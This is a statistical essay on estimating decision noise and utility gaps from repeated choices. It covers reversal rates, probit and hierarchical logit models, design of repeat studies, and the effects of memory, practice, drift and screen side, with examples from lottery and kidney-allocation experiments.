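The choice between the two readings also matters in psychiatry, where researchers often report the "temperature" of choices, which is 1/β. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, discuss a meta-analysis of a task in which participants judged the lengths of lines and earned more rewards for one correct answer than for the other. The meta-analysis linked anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure, to a higher temperature, which could mean that people with anhedonia make noisier choices. But Robinson and Chase note that someone who doesn't much care for either option will also choose more or less at random,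 and so will also have a high fitted temperature.

Economists meet the same difficulty when they assume that everyone has the same β. Wilcox considers two textbook formulas, z^(1−ρ) and z^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ), for the utility of an amount of money z, where ρ measures risk aversion. For ρ between 0 and 1, they describe the same preferences. But the second formula doubles all the utilities of a person with ρ = 0.5 and quadruples those of a person with ρ = 0.75. If two such people have equal β under the second formula, the more risk-averse one has twice the other's β under the first. Whether they count as equally noisy therefore depends on which formula the economist uses.

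Wilcox proposes measuring each gap relative to the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in the pair. This removes the dependence on the formula, and it predicted choices in Hey and Orme's data better than the standard models. But it does not show that the best and worst prizes are equally far apart in value for two different people.

Decision times offer some independent evidence about utility gaps, because people tend to take longer when they value the options almost equally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show how to use this to rank one person's gaps, provided that the noise is symmetric. Suppose Ruth usually picks a holiday in Rome over one in Paris, and over one in Berlin. If she is slower to pick Rome over Paris than over Berlin, then she values Paris closer to Rome, and must prefer Paris to Berlin.

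If Ruth picks Rome with probability p, the comparison uses the (1 − p)/p quantile of the times she takes to pick it, not the average. This is the 25th percentile when p is 0.8 and the 11th when p is 0.9. To compare Ruth's gaps with Daniel's in this way, we would have to assume that they take equally long to choose when their gaps are equal, but Daniel may read more slowly.

The assumption of equal gaps is easier to defend when both sets of answers come from one person. If Ruth's reversal rate on the same pairs rises from 0.18 in the morning to 0.32 at the end of a long shift, and the options are still as far apart in value for her, then her β has fallen by 37%. But she may also care less which option she gets by then, in which case the gaps have shrunk and her β may not have changed.

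## Pooling unequal pairs and planning the number of repeats

Converting a reversal rate to a scaled gap is simple when every pair is equally hard, but in practice some pairs are closer than others. Suppose a woman answers a large set of pairs twice and reverses herself on 25% of them. Every pair might split her answers about 85 to 15. Or, as in the earlier example with four showings, half of the pairs might be coin flips for her while she is certain about the rest. The 25% rate converts to x = 1.76, which is right for every pair in the first case but for none in the second, where x is 0 for half of the pairs and infinite for the others.

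The same thing happens with finite gaps. If x is 0 for half of the pairs and 4 for the other half, the average gap is 2. The average reversal rate is 0.268, which converts to an x of 1.66. If the gap on the easy pairs doubles to 8, the average gap doubles to 4, but the reversal rate falls only to 0.25 and the converted x rises to just 1.76. Once she is nearly sure of an answer, making her surer hardly changes how often she reverses, so we can learn very little from r about the size of the large gaps.

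Converting the average reversal rate can also give too high an answer when all the gaps are below about 1.3, where every pair has a reversal rate above one third. If x is 0 for half of the pairs and 1.2 for the rest, the average gap is 0.6, but the average reversal rate converts to 0.80. Because the error can go in either direction, no single correction factor will fix it.

In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox considers a hypothesis much like the mixed set. He grants that a determined sceptic could explain the switching found across two trials by supposing that every choice probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. He sets the idea aside because he knows of no theory that motivates it. Showing each pair only twice cannot refute it, however many pairs the experiment includes.

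### What a fourth showing adds

Showing each pair four times can distinguish the two sets. If a pair is a coin flip, she splits her answers two to two with probability 6/16 and three to one with probability 8/16. Only half of the pairs in the mixed set are coin flips, so across that set the probabilities are half as large, 18.8% and 25%. In the uniform set, p(1 − p) is 0.125 for every pair, so the probability of a two-to-two split is 6 × 0.125², or 9.4%.

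| Set with r = 0.25 | All four the same | Three to one | Two to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (half coin flips, half certain) | 56.3% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Normally distributed gaps | 54.7% | 31.2% | 14.1% |
| Uniform (every pair 85 to 15) | 53.1% | 37.5% | 9.4% |

(We derive the model behind the middle row below.) With 200 pairs, we would expect about 38 two-to-two splits from the mixed set and 19 from the uniform set, and chance would typically move either count by only about five. Under the sceptic's hypothesis, the ratio of three-to-one splits to two-to-two splits does not depend on r. Any combination of coin flips and certainties should produce four three-to-one splits for every three two-to-two splits, whereas the uniform set should produce four for every two-to-two split.

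A third showing would not have helped, because the share of triples that do not all match is always 1.5r.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove a general limit of this kind in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. They consider a large collection of biased coins, each flipped t times. If p is a coin's probability of heads, the flips can be used to estimate only the averages of p, p² and so on up to the t-th power across the coins. In the worst case, no method can recover the collection of biases with an expected error below 1/(4t), even with unlimited coins. For four flips, that limit is about 0.06 on the probability scale.

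*Efficient Algorithms for Sparse Moment Problems without Separation* (2022) addresses the simpler case where the coins come in only a few types. It cites a proof that recovering k types takes at least the first 2k − 1 of these averages in the worst case, so with two types, we need three flips of each coin. Repeated comparisons usually need more, because "A" and "B" are arbitrary labels and only the evenness of the split matters. To find two unknown levels of difficulty and the share of pairs at each, we would need to show each pair six times.

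### Estimating the rate from several showings

Suppose she sees a pair K times and picks A on k of them. There are K(K − 1)/2 ways to choose two showings, and her answers differ in k(K − k) of them. The share that differ is

2k(K − k)/(K(K − 1)).

Her choices on any two independent showings differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so this share is an unbiased estimate of the pair's reversal rate for any K of at least 2. It also follows from the estimator that Tian and colleagues use for the averages of p and p². If she picks A on seven of ten showings, the estimate is 2 × 7 × 3/90, or 0.47. To estimate r for the whole set, we average over pairs, even if they have different numbers of showings.

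Estimating p by k/K and putting that into 2p(1 − p) gives, on average, only (K − 1)/K of the true rate. With two showings, a true rate of 0.25 would give an average estimate of 0.125.

The unbiased estimate for a single pair can exceed 0.5, the highest possible true rate. It is 0.67 for a two-to-two split and 1 for a reversal on two showings. These values should stay unchanged until after the averaging, because capping each at 0.5 would remove the overestimates but leave the underestimates, making the average too low.

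Averaging log-odds calculated separately for each pair does not work. With two showings, k/K can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so every estimated x is either zero or infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each option's count. A pair with two matching answers then has odds of 2.5 to 0.5 and an estimated x of 1.61, whether the true x is 1 or 10. In the uniform set, the average estimate would be 1.21 instead of 1.76. Ten showings are better but still too few for easy pairs, because all ten answers will match about 60% of the time if p is 0.95.

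Two matching answers are weak evidence of certainty, and we can use the other pairs to estimate how weak. In an example from Tian and colleagues, many coins are flipped twice, and heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each come up a quarter of the time. Nearly all of the coins must then be fair, including those that landed heads twice. For repeated choices, the chance that a third answer matches two that already match is (1 − 1.5r)/(1 − r), where r is the share of pairs that disagree. This is 83% when r = 0.25, in both the uniform and mixed sets.

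### Normally distributed gaps

We can do better by assuming that the utility gaps in a set follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The mean is zero because we choose arbitrarily which option to call A. On each showing, she perceives the gap plus a fresh normal error, and she picks A if the total is positive. This is the probit model. We measure the gaps in units of the error's standard deviation, so the error has a variance of 1.

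Her impressions on the two showings share the same gap but have separate errors. Each impression has variance s² + 1, and their covariance is s², so their correlation is

ρ = s²/(1 + s²).

She reverses when one impression is positive and the other is negative. By a formula that Sheppard published in 1899, this happens with probability

r = arccos(ρ)/π.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives a short geometric proof. Two arrows start at the same point, at an angle whose cosine is ρ, and a line runs through that point in a random direction. The two impressions have opposite signs exactly when the line passes between the arrows, which has probability equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees. A reversal rate of 0.25 therefore means an angle of 45 degrees. Its cosine is 0.71, so s² = 0.71/0.29 and s is about 1.55.

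| Reversal rate | ρ | Spread of gaps (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 4.41 |
| 0.18 | 0.84 | 2.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.55 |
| 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

Geneticists use the same construction for traits that an organism either has or lacks. *General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models* explains that they assume the trait appears when a hidden "liability" crosses a threshold, and that with a probit model they add 1 to the variance for the same reason as here.

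The number s measures the spread of values in the item set relative to the person's noise. When r is one third, s is 1, so the gaps vary as much as her perception of them does. Replacing the items with ones whose gaps were half as large would lower s from 1.55 to 0.78 and raise her reversal rate from 0.25 to 0.38, even though she had not changed. Researchers can therefore compare s across two studies as a measure of noise only if the item sets are equally varied.

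Medical researchers have a similar problem with reliability coefficients, which depend on how much the patients in a study differ. Shoukri, Elkum and Walter (2006), in *Interval estimation and optimal design for the within-subject coefficient of variation*, recommend dividing the measurement error by the average measurement instead. Dividing by the average makes sense for the size of a brain lesion but not for utility, because utility has no natural zero.

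The normal model is easy to check with four showings of each pair. When r = 0.25, it predicts that 14.1% of pairs will split two-to-two, which is between the figures for the mixed and uniform sets. If the observed share is far from the prediction, the gaps probably do not follow a normal distribution, and s is misleading.

### A hierarchical logit

Sheppard's formula gives one number for one set of pairs. Most studies have several people, unequal numbers of showings, and perhaps information about the options. The general method for such data is a hierarchical logit.

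Let θ be the log-odds that a particular person picks A on a particular pair. The model treats each person's θs as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, which plays the same role as s but in logit units. It treats the τs of different people as draws from another distribution. Software fits both layers to all of the answers at once. A pair with two matching answers gets a finite estimate of θ, because the estimate also depends on how often that person reverses on other pairs. The estimate of τ for someone who answered only a few pairs moves towards the group average.

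Fitting a model to each person separately can predict poorly even with a lot of data. Wilcox simulated people whose preferences never changed and fitted a correct model to 100 choices from each of them. Their true choice probabilities would have explained 60% or 70% of the differences between people in how often they made safe choices on new lotteries, but the estimates explained barely 10%. Counting each person's safe choices in the original data predicted these differences better than the estimates did.

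The model should also let people lean in different directions on the same pair. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered two yes-or-no questions about snacks ten times each. Most of them never changed an answer. Nine of these consistently ranked fruit snacks above M&M's, and six did the reverse. Because that split is nearly even, a model with one shared gap per pair would imply that the options were close and the people noisy. The consistency also rules out anything like our uniform set. If everyone's answers had split 85 to 15, only about 4% of people would have given ten matching answers to both questions.

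*Skewed Score* (2025) applies a related regression to AI systems that grade other models' answers. One term measures how highly each question tends to score, and another measures whether particular graders score particular questions differently. In the worked example, some questions are easier than others, but no single question accounts for the disagreement between graders. A regression with the same structure would show whether a person's reversals are concentrated on a few pairs.

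A hierarchical model still cannot separate β from the size of the gaps. If each pair is shown only twice, the data also contain little information about the shape of the distribution of gaps, so the estimate of τ depends on assuming the distribution is normal.

### How many repeated comparisons

With n independent repeated comparisons, the standard error of the reversal rate is

√(r(1 − r)/n).

If the pairs are equally hard, we can get the standard error of x by dividing the standard error of r by r√(1 − 2r), the slope of the curve that relates r to x. With 200 pairs and r = 0.25, the standard errors are about 0.03 for r and 0.17 for x. The rough 95% intervals are then 0.19 to 0.31 for the reversal rate and 1.4 to 2.1 for x. We would need 800 pairs to halve the width of these intervals.

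| Reversal rate | Standard error of r, 200 pairs | Scaled gap (x) | Standard error of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 3.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.021 | 2.89 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 1.76 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 0.035 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 0.45 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The formula for x becomes unreliable as r approaches 0.5, where the slope is zero and a small error in r produces a large error in x. It is also unreliable when reversals are very rare, because ten reversals in 200 comparisons could easily have been five or fifteen by chance.

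For the normal model with 200 pairs and r = 0.25, the standard error of s is about 0.26, which is 16% of the estimate, compared with 10% for x in the uniform set.

Comparing two people's reversal rates takes a lot of data. Ruth and Daniel, from the previous section, had reversal rates of 0.18 and 0.32. If these are their true rates and each of them repeats 40 pairs, the difference of 0.14 is about 1.5 standard errors. They would each need to repeat nearly 150 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

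### When answers cluster by person

These formulas treat every repeated comparison as independent, but some people reverse more than others. We learn less about people in general from ten comparisons by one erratic person than from one comparison by each of ten people.

Suppose people's true reversal rates average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If 20 people repeat 10 pairs each, the standard error of the average rate is 0.037, rather than the 0.031 it would be if everyone had the same rate. If 5 people repeat 40 pairs each, it rises to 0.054, even though the total is still 200 comparisons. So when the goal is to describe a population, recruiting more people is usually better than giving each person more pairs.

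A good way to allow for clustering is to resample by person. With 20 people, the researcher draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher keeps all the answers from each person drawn, calculates r and any quantity derived from it, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error. Because each person's answers stay together, the method also handles overlapping comparisons among three or more showings. It doesn't work well with only a few people. If everyone answered the same pairs and the conclusions are meant to cover other pairs, the researcher needs to resample the pairs too. For a conclusion about Ruth alone, the researcher would resample only her pairs.

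Some researchers instead multiply the variance by a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of comparisons per person and c is the correlation between two comparisons by the same person. In the example above, c is about 0.05. This correlation must be between the yes-or-no outcomes. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns that for logit models, some statistical packages may instead report the correlation on the hidden continuous scale. In the normal model with r = 0.25, for example, the correlation between two showings is 0.71 for her hidden impressions but 0.5 for her actual answers.

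Ignoring clustering can also lead researchers to underestimate the budget an annotation study needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that tracking how the same raters behave across items increases the budget needed for a significant result. On one dataset of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure of accuracy.

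### More pairs or more showings

Suppose the budget is 400 answers and the goal is to estimate the average reversal rate of a large set of pairs. These are the standard errors for four ways of spending it:

| Design | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs, 2 showings | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 133 pairs, 3 showings | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 100 pairs, 4 showings | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 40 pairs, 10 showings | 0.026 | 0.040 |

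Showing each pair three or four times instead of twice helps slightly, because three showings allow three comparisons between answers and four allow six. Ten showings are a bad choice if the pairs vary much, since a sample of 40 pairs may include too many hard ones by chance. If the researcher already has one answer to every pair, it is better to repeat more pairs once than fewer pairs twice. With 200 extra answers, the standard error is 0.031 for 200 pairs repeated once and 0.032 for 100 pairs repeated twice.

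Research on annotation budgets mostly concerns labels from different people, and its advice depends on the goal. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating n documents once ranks translation systems more reliably than rating n/2 documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also favours spreading labels over more items, and reports that each extra label on the same item helps less. In one dataset, the first extra label reduced prediction error (log loss) by 0.583 nats and the second by 0.221.

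But Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the smallest budget needed to tell two AI models apart reliably, and it almost always involved more than ten responses per item. Measures that depend on the full distribution of responses benefited most from additional ones. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also finds that the best way to split a budget between items and responses per item depends on the measure. None of these results transfers directly to repeated comparisons, where, for instance, a design with one rating per item cannot reveal any reversals.

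The case for four showings is stronger if the researcher wants to know how the gaps vary, but she can find this out with fewer answers by showing every pair twice and then showing only the reversed pairs twice more. Starting with 200 pairs, this takes about 500 answers instead of 800. In the mixed set, every reversed pair is a coin flip, so the third and fourth answers will differ 50% of the time. They will differ 25% of the time in the uniform set and about 38% of the time if the gaps are normally distributed. The overall reversal rate must still come from the first two showings, because the later ones cover only pairs that have already been reversed.

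### Which pairs to repeat

Repeating only hard pairs produces more reversals, and it is reasonable if researchers want to study hard pairs, as Wakker and colleagues did. Their participants had a reversal rate of 0.33 on close pairs and 0.16 on the easier fillers. If the pairs within each group were equally hard, those rates would convert to an x of 1.33 and 2.34. Applying 1.33 to the easy pairs would overestimate their reversal rate by a factor of about two.

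The simplest safeguard is to choose the repeated pairs at random from the set the result is meant to describe. If hard pairs are rare, a researcher can repeat more of them and correct for it afterwards. Suppose that 20% of a dataset is hard, with a reversal rate of 0.40, and 80% is easy, with a rate of 0.10. If the researcher repeats 100 pairs of each kind, the raw average is 0.25. Weighting the two rates by their shares of the dataset gives the correct figure, 0.16. This works only if the researcher has repeated some easy pairs, because their reversal rate can't be estimated from hard pairs alone.

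Choosing which pairs to repeat based on earlier answers can also bias the sample. If a researcher repeats pairs on which annotators disagreed, the sample will contain too many close calls, but it will also contain pairs on which each annotator is certain and their preferences differ. The sample's reversal rate could be higher or lower than that of the whole set, depending on which kind is more common.

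## Memory, practice, screen position and drift between showings

The formulas for converting a reversal rate assume that a person's choice probability is the same on both showings and that her first answer does not influence her second. But a participant may remember what she chose an hour ago and choose it again. She may also settle into a routine, favour whatever is on the left of the screen, or change her mind over a week. Memory and practice tend to lower the reversal rate, while drift raises it, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel.

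### Remembering the first answer

Suppose she remembers her first answer on 30% of the pairs and repeats it. Only the other 70% of her second answers can differ from the first, so a true reversal rate of 0.25 appears as 0.175, and the estimated x rises from 1.76 to 2.23. In general, if she recalls and repeats a share m of her answers, the observed reversal rate is (1 − m)r, where r is the true rate. Dividing the observed rate by 1 − m corrects the bias.

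Finding m is the hard part, because a person can reproduce an old answer without remembering it, by thinking about the question again and reaching the same conclusion. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, dealt with this by asking people whether they remembered. They had 115 students and former students in Barcelona rate, from 0 to 10, how easy they found it to deal with important problems in their lives. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, they showed the question again and asked for the original answer. Of those who said they remembered it, 66% got it right, compared with 49% of those who said they did not.

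Schwarz and colleagues take the difference, 17 percentage points, as the effect of memory. Our correction needs a slightly different number. Suppose that people who wrongly believe they remember are right as often as people who admit they don't. If h₁ and h₀ are the success rates of the two groups, the share of the first group who really remember is

(h₁ − h₀)/(1 − h₀).

This is 0.17/0.51, or one third. Since 66% of the participants said they remembered, about 22% of all participants really did. But with so few people, the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could be due to chance.

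An older Dutch study by Van Meurs and Saris (1990), which Schwarz and colleagues partly replicated, found a difference of 34 points after an average of nine minutes. Its estimates suggest that memory stops mattering after about 24 minutes if the questions in between are on a similar topic, and after about 80 minutes if they are not. Schwarz and colleagues saw no decline between 11 and 29 minutes, but their sample was probably too small to show one. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) found in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* that most people cannot recall their answers after four months or more.

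All of this evidence is about survey ratings, so it is a weak guide to repeated choices. It is easier to remember "the left one" than a number from 0 to 10, but harder to remember one lottery pair among a hundred similar ones. Someone who remembers her first answer may also reconsider it.

Camerer's experiment provides a rough check with real lotteries. About 35% of people reversed their choice when the question was repeated late, and 13.3% did when it was repeated immediately. If nobody in the late group relied on memory, 62% of the immediate group must have repeated a remembered answer. But only four of the 30 people in the immediate group reversed, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

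Rettig, Höhne and Blom (2022), in *Memory Effects*, found better recall among people who had given extreme answers. In a choice experiment, the closest equivalent to an extreme answer is presumably a strong preference for one option. The respondent would rarely reverse such a choice anyway, so remembering it hides little noise, and dividing by 1 − m overcorrects. Suppose half of the pairs are coin flips for her and she is certain about the rest, and she remembers 10% of the coin flips and 50% of the others. Her observed reversal rate is 0.225 and her average m is 30%, so the corrected rate is 0.32, compared with a true rate of 0.25.

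Her first answer could also influence her second without her remembering it, for example if choosing a lottery makes it feel familiar. This kind of anchoring would hide noise in the same way, and asking her what she remembers would not detect it. Direct evidence on it is even scarcer. Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021) tested the related idea that people choose less consistently as their memory of the options fades. They found strong evidence against that idea, but their participants' choices were so inconsistent that they looked random, so the experiment is inconclusive.

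### Practice

*Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how consistency changes over many showings. In its first experiment, 166 participants chose between the two lotteries in each of 50 pairs four times in one session. Outcomes ranged from losing £1 to winning £5, and at the end the computer played out one of each participant's choices for real money. In three of the pairs, one lottery was plainly better. The researchers used these pairs to exclude 11 people who seemed to be choosing at random, which left 155 people and 47 pairs.

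On average, any two of a person's four answers to the same pair matched 80.7% of the time, so the reversal rate was 0.19. If the pairs were equally hard, x would be 2.11.

The second experiment had 28 people (after one exclusion) and 72 pairs of more varied lotteries, each shown twelve times over three sessions on different days of one week. Answers matched 76.0% of the time, which is a reversal rate of 0.24 and an x of 1.82. Spicer and colleagues think the rate is higher because many comparisons were between showings far apart.

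In both experiments, consistency fell as the distance between showings grew. Each extra block (one pass through all the pairs) between two showings lowered consistency by nearly three percentage points in the first experiment and by a little under one point in the second. These figures are rough conversions from logistic regression coefficients. Once the analysis allowed for distance, it made no difference whether the two showings were in the same session or on different days.

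People also became more consistent with experience, so a twelfth answer matched the eleventh more often than the second matched the first. Between neighbouring blocks, consistency rose by nearly two points per block in the first experiment, mostly in one step after the earliest comparison, and by about half a point per block in the second. Memory could explain part of this, since someone who has given the same answer several times has had more chances to learn it.

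Spicer and colleagues were mainly interested in the order of the questions. Most experiments shuffle the questions before repeating them, so a lottery might look generous after one pair and stingy after another. If this caused many of the reversals, people should be more consistent when the order stays the same, but they were not. In the first experiment, blocks with the same order were always two blocks apart, which could have hidden an effect. The second experiment varied the distance and still found no effect, with data favouring "no effect" over "some effect" by about 200 to 1.

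People can become more consistent without learning which lottery is better. In the first experiment, the share of choices that favoured the lottery with the higher expected value (its average payout) fell by 1.7 points per block, and it fell for nearly 88% of participants. The share that favoured the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst prize rose by 2.2 points per block. In the second experiment, people increasingly chose the lottery whose worst prize was better, but how often they chose the one with the higher expected value did not change significantly. Spicer and colleagues suggest that people were settling on simple, safety-seeking rules.

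This matters when converting reversals into β. A researcher who took the difference in expected value as the utility gap, and fitted a logit curve to each block of the first experiment separately, could easily find β per pound falling across blocks, while x estimated from the reversal rates would rise. Both results could be correct, because participants who pay more attention to the worst prize have different utility gaps from the ones the researcher assumed.

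Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, had studied the same question earlier, using five showings in shuffled orders. Noise decreased with repetition for some participants and remained high for others. On average, answers matched those from the previous block 89.8% of the time, compared with 80.7% in Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, which used a reduced version of the same lotteries. But the 80.7% also includes comparisons between blocks that were further apart. By Spicer and colleagues' estimate of the distance effect, neighbouring blocks alone would have given about 82.5%, so most of the difference has some other cause. One possibility is that Hey drew the probabilities as segmented circles instead of writing them as fractions.

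A single retest may not be enough for a practice effect to show. Morkbak and Olsen (2015), in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, gave people the same 12 choice tasks in two surveys with real money at stake and found no significant change in the amount of noise.

The remedy depends on whose noise the researcher wants to measure. A patient usually chooses a treatment once, so the first two showings are the best guide to how noisy that decision is. An annotator who will label thousands of chatbot answers soon becomes practised, so later showings, after a few warm-up questions, would describe her noise better. An average over ten showings doesn't describe either person's noise very well.

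### A test for drift

If a person picks A over B 90% of the time on Monday and 60% of the time on Thursday, some of her reversals between the two days come from drift rather than noise. We can separate drift from noise by showing her the pair twice in each session.

Let p₁ be her probability of picking A in the first session and p₂ her probability in the second. One answer from each session will differ with probability

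p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

Two answers from the first session differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two from the second with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). The average of these is

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves p₁² + p₂² − 2p₁p₂, so

reversals between sessions − average reversals within sessions = (p₁ − p₂)².

In the example, she reverses 42% of the time between sessions. Within sessions she reverses 18% of the time on Monday and 48% on Thursday, an average of 33%. The difference between 42% and 33% is 0.09, the square of 0.3.

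If we average over many people and pairs, the difference gives the average squared change. It can be negative only because of sampling error, and changes in opposite directions do not cancel. Comparing how many people chose A in each session can miss such changes, because that number stays the same if half of the participants move towards A and half move away.

The disadvantage is that squaring makes small changes hard to detect. A change of 0.1 in p adds only one percentage point to the reversal rate. With 200 pairs, each shown twice in both sessions and each with r = 0.25, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so we could easily miss a typical change of 0.15. Even a 50% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 would require about 1,800 pairs. But a change too small to detect has little effect on the estimate of r.

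Memory can produce false evidence of drift, since people remember more within a session than between sessions. Suppose p never changes, r is 0.25, and she repeats 10% of her answers from memory within a session but none between sessions. The within-session rate drops to 0.225 while the between-session rate stays at 0.25, and the difference of 0.025 looks like a change of 0.16 in p. Unless the repeats within each session are well spaced, it is safer to treat the result as an upper limit on drift.

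The effect of distance that Spicer and colleagues found could likewise come from memory or drift. In their second experiment, with experience held constant, their estimates imply that answers matched about 78% of the time in neighbouring blocks and about 71% of the time in the first and last blocks. If memory played no part and nothing changed between neighbouring blocks, a typical choice probability must have moved by about 0.26 over the week, but if memory explains the whole seven-point difference, there was no drift.

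### Two studies of who should get a kidney

Two studies of moral choices have the right structure for this test. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) and *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants saw pairs of fictional patients and decided which one should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions included details such as how many years of life each patient would gain, how long they had been waiting, and how many people depended on them. Both teams want to know whether a single survey is a sound basis for training an AI system to reflect people's moral views.

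Boerstler and colleagues ran up to ten sessions on weekdays over two weeks, with 60 pairs per session. They included the same six pairs in every session, showing each pair once in their first study and twice in their second. They intended three to be easy and three to be contested. Keswani and colleagues ran up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average, and showed six pairs twice per session. Both teams shuffled the order of the patients and of their features to make it harder for participants to recognise a pair.

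| Study | People analysed | Showings of each repeated pair | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, Study One | 19 | up to 10 | 1% or less on easy pairs, 5% to 10% on the others |
| Boerstler and colleagues, Study Two | 52 | up to 20 | 1% or less on easy pairs, 12% to 14% on contested ones |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | 6 to 10 | 6% to 20% |

Instability here is the share of answers that differ from the participant's usual answer to that pair. It is lower than the reversal rate. Someone who picks the same patient on 17 of 20 showings has an instability of 15%, but comparing every two of her showings gives a reversal rate of 2 × 17 × 3/(20 × 19), or 27%. Instability is also hard to compare across studies with different numbers of showings. Someone who answers ten showings by tossing a coin will, on average, give her more common answer 62% of the time, so her average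 instability will be 38% rather than 50%.

The averages and standard deviations reported in Boerstler and colleagues' second study imply a reversal rate of about 0.20 for the three contested pairs and about 0.01 for the easy pairs. The rate for the contested pairs is in the middle of the usual range for lottery choices, although the stakes are imaginary lives rather than small sums of money. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the least stable pair had an instability of 20% over ten showings, which implies a reversal rate between 0.22 and 0.36, depending on how much people differ.

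The drift test needs separate reversal rates within and between sessions, but these instability figures combine the two. Twenty showings over ten sessions allow 190 comparisons, of which only ten are within a session, and ten showings over five sessions allow 45, of which five are. The 0.20 is therefore close to a between-session rate. If the within-session rate were 0.16, a typical choice probability would have changed by about 0.2 between sessions. If the within-session rate were also 0.20, there would be no sign of drift. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate the two rates separately.

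Both teams also looked for changes in preferences by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, but this evidence is harder to interpret. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, logistic models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction 82.7% of the time, compared with 77.7% for models of different people. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, the models' predictions still matched only 89.3% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a rule precisely. Ordinary noise would lower that figure further even if a participant's preferences were steady, so the gap between 82.7% and 89.3% doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

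Keswani and colleagues have better evidence, because they checked whether agreement between the models fell as the time between sessions grew. It did, which steady noise would not cause, but the correlation was only −0.12. They then looked at the 153 people who were below the median on both consistency in the repeated pairs and agreement between models. A model trained on one session of these people's answers usually made more errors the further ahead it predicted. This looks like real drift in part of the group, though growing fatigue could also explain it.

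The models of some of the more consistent participants also changed, coming to rely on fewer features over the sessions, much as Spicer and colleagues' participants drifted towards simple rules. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could reflect tiredness or a considered view about what matters, and that we can't tell which from the choices alone.

Both studies lost many people. Only 35% of the participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second study gave all 600 answers, and Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 of the 1,227 people who had passed the attention checks. This dropout probably makes people look less noisy than they are. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* finds that people who opted to take a retest had already been more consistent in the first survey. Researchers can check for this by repeating some pairs within the first session and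 comparing the reversal rates of those who leave and those who stay.

### Swapping left and right

Many people slightly favour options on one side of the screen. Suppose an option's log-odds of being chosen rise by 0.5 when it is on the left and fall by 0.5 when it is on the right. If x is 1 for a pair, she picks the better option with probability 0.82 when it is on the left and 0.62 when it is on the right.

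If the options swap sides between the two showings, she reverses with probability

0.82 × 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.18 = 0.42.

If the options stay on the same sides, her reversal rate is 0.30 with the better option on the left and 0.47 with it on the right, an average of 0.38. Without side bias, the rate would be 0.39. Swapping the sides therefore makes her look noisier than she is, with an estimated x of 0.83, and keeping them the same makes her look slightly less noisy, with an estimated x of 1.05.

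The identity for drift applies here too. Moving an option across the screen changes p by about 0.2, and squaring that gives the 0.04 difference between the two reversal rates.

It is better to place the options at random on each showing, so that about half of the repeats swap sides. Someone who always picks the left-hand option would never reverse if the sides stayed the same, and would reverse every time if they always swapped. The researcher can check for this bias by reporting separate reversal rates for repeats that swap sides and repeats that don't. If the rates differ noticeably, the researcher can add a term for screen side to the logit model, which then estimates the bias and x together.

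A small side bias adds little to the reversal rate. Surveys with lists of answers give a rough idea of how large the bias might be. According to *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, Payne reported in 1951 that people chose an answer about six percentage points more often when it was near the top of a list than when it was in the middle. If swapping sides changed p by six points, the reversal rate would rise by less than half a point.

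### Testing for independence

With many showings of the same pair, we can test the independence assumption by looking at the order of the answers. Suppose she picks A on 16 of 20 showings. If the answers are independent and p is constant, the four Bs should be scattered at random, and she should switch answers about 6.4 times on average. If she picks A sixteen times in a row and then B four times, she switches only once, which suggests drift. Switching much more often than 6.4 times would suggest deliberate alternation.

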